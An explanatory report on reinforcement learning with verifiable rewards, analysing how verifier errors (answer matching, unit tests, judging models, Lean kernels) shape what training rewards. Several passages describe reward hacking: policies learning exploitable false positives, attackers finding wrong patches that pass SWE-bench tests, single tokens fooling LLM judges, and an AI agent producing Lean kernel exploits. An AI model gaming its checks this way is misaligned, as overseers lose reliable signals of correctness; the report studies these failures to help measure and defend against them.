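# Can reinforcement learning and search produce true outputs without an internal evaluator?

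## What selection, truth-tracking and an evaluator are

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring what it does and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In search, a program generates many candidates and keeps those that score best, usually without changing the system that produced them. Developers of large language models use both to obtain correct mathematics, working code and true answers to questions. Both select among outputs the model has already produced, and it is not obvious where the difference between true and false enters the process.

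Most of what follows uses one small example, in which a language model answers the problem 17 × 24 eight times. Its answers vary because it draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. Two answers end in 408, which is correct. Two end in 398, and the rest end in four other wrong numbers.

### Selection-based training

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In the example, the policy gives 408 a probability of roughly one quarter. The *reward* is the number the training procedure gives an output, here 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. *Selection-based training* generates outputs, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, without showing the model how to produce them. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to imitate text that someone has chosen for it.

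The score can come from a learned judge, as in preference tuning, or from a program, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) draws this distinction. The program might run a unit test or check for an exact match with a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 combined such rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced.

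For each problem GRPO samples a group of G outputs, gives output i a reward r_i, and computes an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

In the example G is 8, and the rewards are two ones and six zeros. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which makes the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct output therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong output one of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.)

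The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token (the fragment of text that a model emits at one step) more likely if its output had a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage was negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. A clipping rule stops changes in a token's probability from improving the training objective beyond a set limit in each round, and the original version adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. A correct answer has more influence when correct answers are rare. If only one answer in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each correct answer if there had been seven.

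If all eight outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards any group whose samples are all correct or all incorrect. Selection can therefore raise the probability of 408 only if the policy already produces it sometimes. That ability comes from earlier training, mostly on text written by people.

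Correctness affected the calculation only through the rewards. Suppose the answer key misprints the product of 17 and 24 as 398.

| Final answer | Samples | Advantage with the correct key | Advantage with the misprinted key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 398 | 2 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Other numbers | 4 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The mean and standard deviation are the same in both cases. With the misprinted key, the same training procedure makes 398 more common and 408 less common, the opposite of what it would do with the correct key. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the checking program accepts, including wrong answers.

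The formula also works the same way whatever produces the scores. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses a rule-based checker, while Shao and colleagues used a learned reward model. They also describe training methods from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO in terms of a data source, a reward function, and an algorithm that turns the reward into a coefficient for each token. In GRPO, the policy itself supplies the data and the algorithm is the arithmetic above, so any information about truth that the policy does not already contain must come from the reward function.

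That information is also coarse. When the reward depends only on the final answer, all the tokens of an output share one advantage, so a mistaken step in a solution that reaches the correct answer, 408, gets the same +1.73 as a sound step. Shao and colleagues also tried process supervision, in which a second model scores each reasoning step. Gupta and Joshi point out that a designer who wants valid reasoning as well as correct answers must count it as a checker error when the checker accepts a correct answer reached through flawed steps.

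### Truth-tracking

An output *tracks the truth* when the system gives it because it is true, so that the output would change if the facts did. The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement from his book of 1981, proposes that a person S knows a claim p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. Had p been false, S would not have held this belief.
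4. In slightly different situations where p is still true, S still believes it.

Philosophers now usually call the third condition *sensitivity* and the fourth *adherence*. Nozick says a belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth". To apply the conditions to a language model, we can replace "believes" with "answers" and leave aside whether models have beliefs.

Nozick adds the fourth condition, which looks redundant because p is true and S does believe it, to exclude cases like the following. A man floats in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. His belief is true, and it is sensitive because he would not hold it outside the tank. Yet the operators could have given him any other belief. In nearby situations where he is in the tank and they choose differently, he does not believe that he is there, so he fails adherence. A policy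 drilled on the single string "408" is in a comparable position, because a trainer with the misprinted key would have instilled "398" just as easily.

Nozick later revised both conditions so that the method of forming the belief stays fixed. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, retells the case that prompted the change. A grandmother sees her grandson running about and believes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him out of sight and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still seems to know that he is well, because she formed the belief by looking at him, and she would have noticed an illness that way. Barrington objects that Nozick offers no principled way to say how broadly or narrowly to describe a method, and that the verdict can depend on the description. The objection also applies to models, because anyone testing whether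 a model's answers track the truth has to decide in advance what stays constant (the weights, the instructions, the available tools) and what varies.

Truth-tracking is also hard to define for arithmetic, because 17 × 24 is 408 in every possible situation, and asking what the model would answer if 408 were wrong has no clear sense. Becker and Black report in *The resilience of sensitivity* that the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush made this point about logical truths in general, which are false in no possible world, so a sensitivity test cannot apply to them. The practical remedy is to vary the problem instead of the fact. If the prompt changes from 17 × 24 to 17 × 25, a truth-tracking policy changes its answer from 408 to 425. Truth-tracking in mathematics is then a property of how a policy handles a family of problems, and no single answer can establish it.

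According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists reject sensitivity as an account of knowledge, chiefly because it implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. Many prefer *safety*, which requires that p be true in all nearby situations where S believes p. This dispute matters less here, because the question is whether a model's outputs depend on the facts over a stated range of cases, not whether the model has knowledge. But safety does correspond to what a user usually wants, which is for the model to be right when it gives an answer.

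Truth-tracking differs from *benchmark accuracy*, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. Suppose the two correct samples in the example used different working. One adds 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408. The other uses 350 and 58 for the same two products, and still gets 408 because the errors cancel. A checker that reads only the last line gives both samples a reward of 1, and a benchmark counts both as correct. On 17 × 25, the first procedure gives 340 + 85 = 425, while the second, with its wrong value for 17 × 20, gives 350 + 85 = 435. The second sample was right by luck, and philosophers have long denied that such successes are knowledge; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* cites Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain for this view.

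Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, applies a similar distinction to language models. He uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, for any patterned support that makes a system's successes likely to survive checks and changed conditions, and he contrasts "lucky fit" with "robust answerability". For example, a calibrated laboratory assay may produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", but so may a text-only model, because such numbers suit the genre. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only the assay's figure would have been different if the sample had contained more lead. Reynolds recommends testing by perturbation, after declaring the target and the range of changes.

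*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. A model can be well calibrated and still track the truth very poorly. If it gets a quarter of a large set of problems right and states 25% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Conversely, a model that multiplies correctly 99 times out of 100 but always states 60% confidence is badly calibrated, although its answers track the truth closely.

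### Three places for an evaluator

Three different things could distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. The *verifier* is anything outside the policy that accepts or rejects its outputs, such as an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker, a judging model or a person. The *critic* is a learned part of the training algorithm that estimates the reward the policy can expect, and developers usually discard it after training. An *inner evaluator* is a part or state of the trained model that distinguishes likely-correct from likely-wrong outputs and affects what the model does.

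In the arithmetic example, the verifier is the answer key together with the program that compares each final number with it. How often real verifiers err, and in which direction, has to be measured. Reynolds argues that a training loop with a checker detects and corrects errors, but only on the targets the checker covers and only while it runs. After training, the model carries the effects of past corrections in its weights, but a new discrepancy cannot affect its output unless someone attaches a tool, a reviewer or some other live check. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it leaves open whether training can also build a checking process into the weights. Reynolds would require that any such process not merely repeat the errors of the process it checks.

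Despite its name, the critic only supplies a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the reward to make the training signal less noisy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives, trains a critic alongside the policy. Shao and colleagues note that the critic is typically comparable in size to the policy and adds heavily to the memory and computation that training needs.

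Leaving the critic out does not change what the policy learns on average, for a mathematical reason. A basic policy-gradient method estimates the direction of improvement by sampling an output o for a problem q and multiplying its reward by ∇ log π(o|q), the change in parameters that would most increase the output's log-probability. Now subtract from the reward a baseline b that may depend on the problem but not on the sampled output. On average this removes

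b × Σ π(o|q) ∇ log π(o|q) = b × Σ ∇π(o|q) = b × ∇1 = 0

with the sums running over all possible outputs. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total cannot change, and the subtracted term vanishes whatever the value of b. The spread of the estimates does change. Take a toy policy with one parameter, the log-odds of answering 408, which it now does with probability 0.25. Without a baseline, a sample yields an estimate of 0.75 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with an average of 0.1875 and a variance of 0.105. With a baseline of 0.25 the two estimates become 0.5625 and 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, and the variance falls to 0.047. Even an absurd baseline of 10 would preserve the average, at the price of far noisier estimates.

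GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline and needs no critic. It does not match the theorem exactly, because each output's own reward is part of that average. For independent samples, this multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 in the example, without changing its direction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight different problems receive. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division. In many PPO configurations, the critic's predictions serve as a baseline and also stand in for future rewards, so an inaccurate critic can bias the gradient. But even an excellent critic only predicts the verifier's rewards, so one trained with the misprinted key would learn to predict a high reward for 398.

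In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training with GRPO, which uses no critic, raised their model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. A separate reward model still scored each of the 64 outputs sampled per question.

The phrase "without an evaluator" can thus make three different claims. The first is that training can succeed without a critic, which is established. The second is that it can succeed without a verifier, which is much more doubtful, since nothing in the update would then favour true outputs unless some substitute for the verifier happened to agree with the truth. The third is that a trained model can be reliably correct yet contain no inner evaluator. The arithmetic of GRPO does not settle this third claim, because the update rewards outputs regardless of the internal process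 that produces them. A policy might answer 408 through a dependable multiplication routine that assesses nothing, or through one that checks its intermediate results, and both would earn the same reward.

Anyone who trains or judges such a system faces three questions. What does the selecting, and how closely do its choices match the truth? If a verifier has known faults, how will those faults affect the results of training or search? And does the finished model contain anything that separates its correct outputs from its wrong ones, so that its answers might still track the truth on problems no verifier checked?

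## Finding the verifier and measuring its errors

An auditor can identify what selects the outputs by tracing one output's reward back to the comparison that produced it. The designer of the 17 × 24 exercise wants to reward correct multiplication, but the program may only compare the text after the last equals sign with a string in a file. Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter: the reference answer may be wrong or incomplete, the code that extracts the answer may have the wrong settings, the checker itself may err, and the policy may have enough access to alter the verifier or its surroundings. Reading the checker's source code is therefore not enough, because the answer key and the policy's permissions are stored elsewhere.

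| Verifier | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Whether the final answer matches a reference | The working, and whether the reference is right | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms |
| Unit tests | What a program does on chosen inputs | What it does on all other inputs | Accepts wrong programs |
| Judging model | Whether another model finds the answer correct | Anything the judging model misreads or overlooks | Accepts wrong answers |
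| Proof kernel | Whether each step of a formal proof follows | Whether the formal statement means what people intended | Rejects incomplete proofs; very rarely accepts a false one |

A verifier's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi's survey compiles measurements of both rates from many primary studies.

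### Answer matching

A program that compares strings treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and most answer-matching errors are of this kind. In a test reported in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Huang and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that such checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics but 42% to 65% on general-science questions.

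A checker's error rate depends on its settings as much as on its software, so an auditor who knows only which library was used knows little about the error rate. Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them.

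Xin also found that one checker always accepts an answer that is off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. For example, it would accept 40,801 for 170 × 240, which is 40,800. A benchmark whose answers are all below 10,000 would never reveal this false positive.

Published percentages about verifiers often have different denominators. One audit in the survey examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' 10.4%, which is a share of correct answers rather than of rejections. If a policy is right 86% of the time, a checker that rejects 10.4% of correct answers and every wrong one will reject about 89 correct and 140 wrong answers in every thousand. Correct answers then make up about 39% of its rejections.

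### Unit tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A function that always returns 408 will pass a suite whose only test is 17 × 24. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that models' measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. Extended suites can also reject correct programs. The original tests for MBPP, a similar benchmark, accept 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejects, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong.

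In *Auditing reward hackability in code RL training environments*, Rajan (2026) deliberately searched for false positives in SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real faults in open-source software and a set of tests decides whether each repair, or patch, succeeds. An automated attacker tried to find a wrong patch that passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks when it could revise its attempts, and for 18.4% with a single attempt. These are shares of tasks, and the chance that an ordinary wrong patch passes may be much lower. But the share of vulnerable tasks is more worrying for a trainer, because selection can reinforce any exploit the policy finds.

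In Rajan's study, tests written by a language model had the opposite fault, and 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference patch. So whether a test suite errs by accepting wrong patches or by rejecting correct ones depends on who wrote it.

### Judging models

Another language model used as the verifier can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar notation, but its verdict can depend on wording unrelated to correctness. On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues' model verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

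Answers with far less content can also pass. Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested single symbols, such as a colon, and stock phrases that usually open a piece of reasoning in *One token to fool LLM-as-a-judge*. According to Gupta and Joshi, these raised the average false-positive rate of two open models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to about 81% and 67%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, the averages were about 15% and 6%. All four models date from 2024, and newer judges may well reject these strings. But other researchers found new strings by searching a judge's own likely outputs, and the more realistic ones still produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges built from Llama models.

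Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. Kohli (2026) estimates that a panel of nine frontier models carries about as much information as two independent votes.

### The Youden index and precision

The *Youden index* J combines the two error rates. Write ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, a correct output earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong output earns ρ⁺. J is the difference:

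J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often has J = 0, and a negative J means that it favours wrong ones. For the two verifiers on MATH-500:

- rule-based checker: J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896
- model verifier: J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502

J measures the average strength of the signal, which matters for predicting training, but it doesn't measure the share of accepted outputs that are correct. That share, the verifier's *precision*, also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose the policy produces 1,000 answers and a quarter are right, as with 17 × 24. The model verifier accepts 83.8% of the 250 correct answers, or about 210, and 33.6% of the 750 wrong ones, or 252. Only about 45% of the 462 accepted answers are correct, so a collection of all of them would be more than half wrong, although the verifier is much better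 than chance.

With the same error rates, precision rises to 88% if the policy is right 75% of the time and falls to 12% if it is right 5% of the time. So the verifier's approval is least trustworthy on the hard problems where people most need it.

Two verifiers with a similar J can also differ greatly in precision. Gupta and Joshi cite the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which wrongly rejects far more answers than it wrongly accepts.

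| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J | Precision if a quarter of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 100% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.588 | 91% |
| Model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 45% |

The AceMath rates come from test sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so the comparison illustrates the formula but does not rank the products.

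To estimate these rates, an auditor needs a random sample of the policy's own outputs, including ones the verifier rejected, and a trusted judgment of each. Even if the verifier accepts none of n wrong outputs, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/n (the 95% upper confidence limit), which is 1% when n is 300.

The estimate can also go out of date. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge that saw no reference answer rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's. J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, so it was at most 0.17 against the strong generator. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates at the start and end of training and testing model verifiers with adversarial inputs.

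*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, likewise lists agreement with human labels as only one of three ways to test a verifier. The other two are examining the policy trained with it and searching for inputs it scores wrongly.

### Proof kernels

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. A language model may need a thousand guesses to prove that 17 × 24 = 408, but no number of guesses will produce a valid proof that it equals 398.

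This makes the kernel the strongest verifier available for selection. If a proof uses only axioms that people accept and the kernel works correctly, the kernel's acceptance of the proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from those axioms. Both conditions failed in public demonstrations in 2026.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how an extra axiom can ruin a proof. The security firm found that Lean's logical definition of a string operation returned an empty string for a certain input, while the compiled version returned the whole original string. A proof that relied on both results could show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's. The problem came from a feature called native_decide, which adds an axiom that the compiler's results are right, and not from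 Lean's kernel. A command that lists a theorem's axioms exposed the added one, but a reviewer who checked only that Lean had accepted the proof would have missed it.

Faults in the kernel are more serious. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.2, from 28 July, describe a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. An independently written kernel called nanoda did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda to pass both kernels. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the cause was an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

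The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.1, from 21 August, list more bugs of this kind. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found one with the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then produced two exploits for it. The nanoda kernel rejected both, but it accepted a different bogus proof that exploited another bug in the official kernel.

Checking a proof with several kernels protects well against accidental errors, because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another written in a different language, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. If two kernels each accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, only one faulty proof in a million would pass both. This estimate doesn't apply to a deliberate search, which needs to find only one faulty proof that both accept. Reinforcement learning against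 a kernel also searches for proofs that the kernel accepts, whether or not they are valid.

Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test suite, directly measures a checker's errors. A version from May 2026 contained 140 cases that a checker should accept and 97 that it should reject. The cases are chosen to test particular features, so a perfect score mainly rules out faults that someone has thought of. Even if the cases were a random sample, a checker that rejected all 97 could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%.

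### From the formal statement to the intended claim

Even a faultless kernel cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the problem people had in mind. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0. Formalising "a − b + b = a" for natural numbers therefore produces a false statement, since a = 3 and b = 5 give 5 on the left. The opposite mistake is to include contradictory assumptions, which make the theorem vacuously true and often trivial to prove.

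Such mistakes are common in benchmarks for theorem provers. *Faults in our formal benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which were proved mechanically. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, empty statements and loopholes in the testing software inflate scores, while unprovable statements lower them. These faults can make a score wrong even when the kernel has no errors.

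Automatic translation introduces similar errors. In a training method that Gupta and Joshi describe, a program translates an ordinary answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. About 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct, so the verifier as a whole is much less precise than its kernel could be alone.

For AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, accurate translation mattered more in competition than in training. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat what led to proofs that Lean accepts. It contributed to a silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind described in a *Nature* paper that Lean's timeline dates to November 2025. A mistranslated problem does limited damage in training, because the reward is still correct for the theorem as written and the policy still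 gets practice at proving things. For the competition, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a valid proof of a mistranslated problem would not have solved the original.

Formal checks outside mathematics are also limited by the data and rules they use. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot's gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table. A program can compute the exact degree to which a recorded movement satisfies the rule, but the sensors that recorded it are imperfect, and the rule may not cover everything the task requires.

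### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The most demanding use of Lean so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no human-readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

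The same Hindustan Times article predicted a review could take weeks, but the Lean community took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds that closely match the weaknesses described above.

- The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it. Its correctness does not depend on Alpöge or Claude.
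- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly Mathlib's statement. One of them, Lean's comparator, works from a trusted statement and a list of permitted axioms, so an altered claim or an added assumption should not pass.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. For con-leche and con-ron there is also a formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, that these two checkers reject every invalid proof.

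The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have affected them. After the bugs of July and August, the main worry was that someone could search for a fault shared by several ordinary kernels, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The two checkers that have been formally proved reliable address that worry.

Later checks have supported the result. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that they wrote to be readable and one of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science (2026). A day later the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, reported that he had finished checking the compact version and that the software had found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results from his own checks. Alpöge had by then withdrawn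 a statement that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he said was a joke.

The formal evidence that the theorem is true is therefore very strong, and it does not depend on Claude's reliability. A proof would have to pass the same kernels whether the model guessed wildly or carefully checked its own work. The proof does not show whether Claude contains an inner evaluator.

Human understanding is much less advanced. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account of the ideas with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but several intermediate results still lack a readable proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, thinks no human yet fully understands the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided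 whether to award the prize. Its rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

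## Predicting what training does with a verifier's errors

A verifier's error rates describe outputs it has already judged, but a trainer also needs to predict how thousands of updates against that verifier will change the policy. The Youden index J largely predicts this when the errors are random, but a J measured before training can be badly misleading if the policy can learn to cause the errors.

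### Random errors

An error is *random* if it depends only on whether the output is correct, as though the verifier judged perfectly and then sometimes reversed its verdict by chance. Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the reward the verifier gives. By the definition of J, a wrong output earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns ρ⁺ + J:

E[r | r*] = ρ⁺ + J r*

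Now suppose the policy is right with probability c. Its average reward is ρ⁺ + Jc, and subtracting that average leaves:

- for a correct output, (ρ⁺ + J) − (ρ⁺ + Jc) = J(1 − c)
- for a wrong output, ρ⁺ − (ρ⁺ + Jc) = −Jc

After subtracting the baseline, a perfect verifier would give correct outputs a reward of 1 − c and incorrect outputs −c, where c is the fraction of outputs that are correct. Random errors multiply both rewards, on average, by J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate matters only through J, because subtracting the baseline removes any bonus that every output receives on average. For 17 × 24, where c is 0.25, the model verifier has a J of 0.502, so the average rewards are +0.38 and −0.13 instead of +0.75 and −0.25.

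Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact only if the algorithm does nothing to the rewards except subtract their mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the verifier's errors change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong outputs then becomes J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) is that standard deviation and q = ρ⁺ + Jc is the share of outputs the verifier accepts. In the example, the gap falls from 2.31 with a perfect verifier to 1.01, which is 44% of its former size, compared with 50% if the algorithm only subtracts the mean.

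Rad and colleagues then derive how accuracy changes over training. In their simplest case, where an answer is just right or wrong, the equation is

dc/dt = η (J/σ) c²(1 − c)²

Here η is the learning rate. One factor of c(1 − c) comes from the effect of the update on the log-odds of a correct answer, and the other from converting log-odds back into a probability. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction:

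- If J is above zero, accuracy rises towards 100%.
- If J is zero, accuracy drifts without direction.
- If J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero.

Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is above zero, a smaller J slows learning but does not change its eventual outcome. With J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

The prediction assumes that the error rates don't vary with the question or the content of the answer, that the updates are small, and that the policy already answers correctly some of the time, since c = 0 stays at 0. It also assumes no penalty for drifting from a reference model, although the original GRPO includes one. With such a penalty, Rad and colleagues find that accuracy settles at an intermediate level that depends on J, so longer training cannot make up for a noisy verifier. The equation also treats each question separately,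 whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them.

### Tests on code and mathematics

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. A test suite judged each program, and the researchers reversed some verdicts at random. They did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting, without a drift penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

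| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. But the runs were too short to show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, so they support the claim about direction better than the claim about the final result.

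Accuracy fell more at J = −0.1 than the equation predicts. At the model's starting accuracy, the equation predicts a signal about fifteen times weaker than with a perfect verifier, yet accuracy changed more than it did with the perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model deteriorated, it wrote answers that exceeded the length limit. These received no reward even when they might have been correct, which would have pushed J lower.

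The two runs with J = 0.3 also differ, with false positives doing more harm than false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, can explain this. The model failed most problems, so a verifier that made only false negatives accepted few outputs. The rewards then varied little, and dividing by a small σ enlarged the signal. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 for that verifier and 0.68 for the one that made only false positives, although the difference is smaller in practice with only eight outputs per group. For a policy that is usually right, J/σ would be larger for the verifier that made only false positives.

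In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO and reversed the rewards for a random share f of the questions. Every wrong answer to an affected question earned 1 and every correct answer earned 0, so J = 1 − 2f. With 40% reversed, J is only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, the model failed to learn.

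Learning was also much faster than a J of 0.2 would suggest. A second experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests why. They ignored the answers altogether, rewarded the model for phrases such as "First, I need to", and penalized repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the reasoning grew too long to finish. Most of the improvement therefore came from bringing out an ability the model already had, which required very little information about which answers were correct. The results show that this model tolerated noise on this benchmark, but they are much weaker evidence about learning to solve problems that the model could not already solve.

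Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, is the main exception. According to Gupta and Joshi, its training collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards. At that rate, J is 0.4, which predicts slower learning but no collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's weaker reasoning before training.

Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey found limits to this tolerance. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards of whole groups of outputs at rates up to 15%, results stayed within two points of the clean result, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a drift penalty and no clipping. Random errors lowered their results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the clipping recovered about six points in a short test.

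### Errors that a policy can exploit

A *systematic* error depends on some property of the output or the question, such as a word, a format or a topic. A policy can learn to produce some of these properties. The trigger of a false positive is the property that makes the verifier accept a wrong output. A false positive is *exploitable* if its trigger appears often enough for training to reinforce it.

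Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to add and subtract long decimals (for example, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756). The table gives pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, on 500 new problems.

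| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
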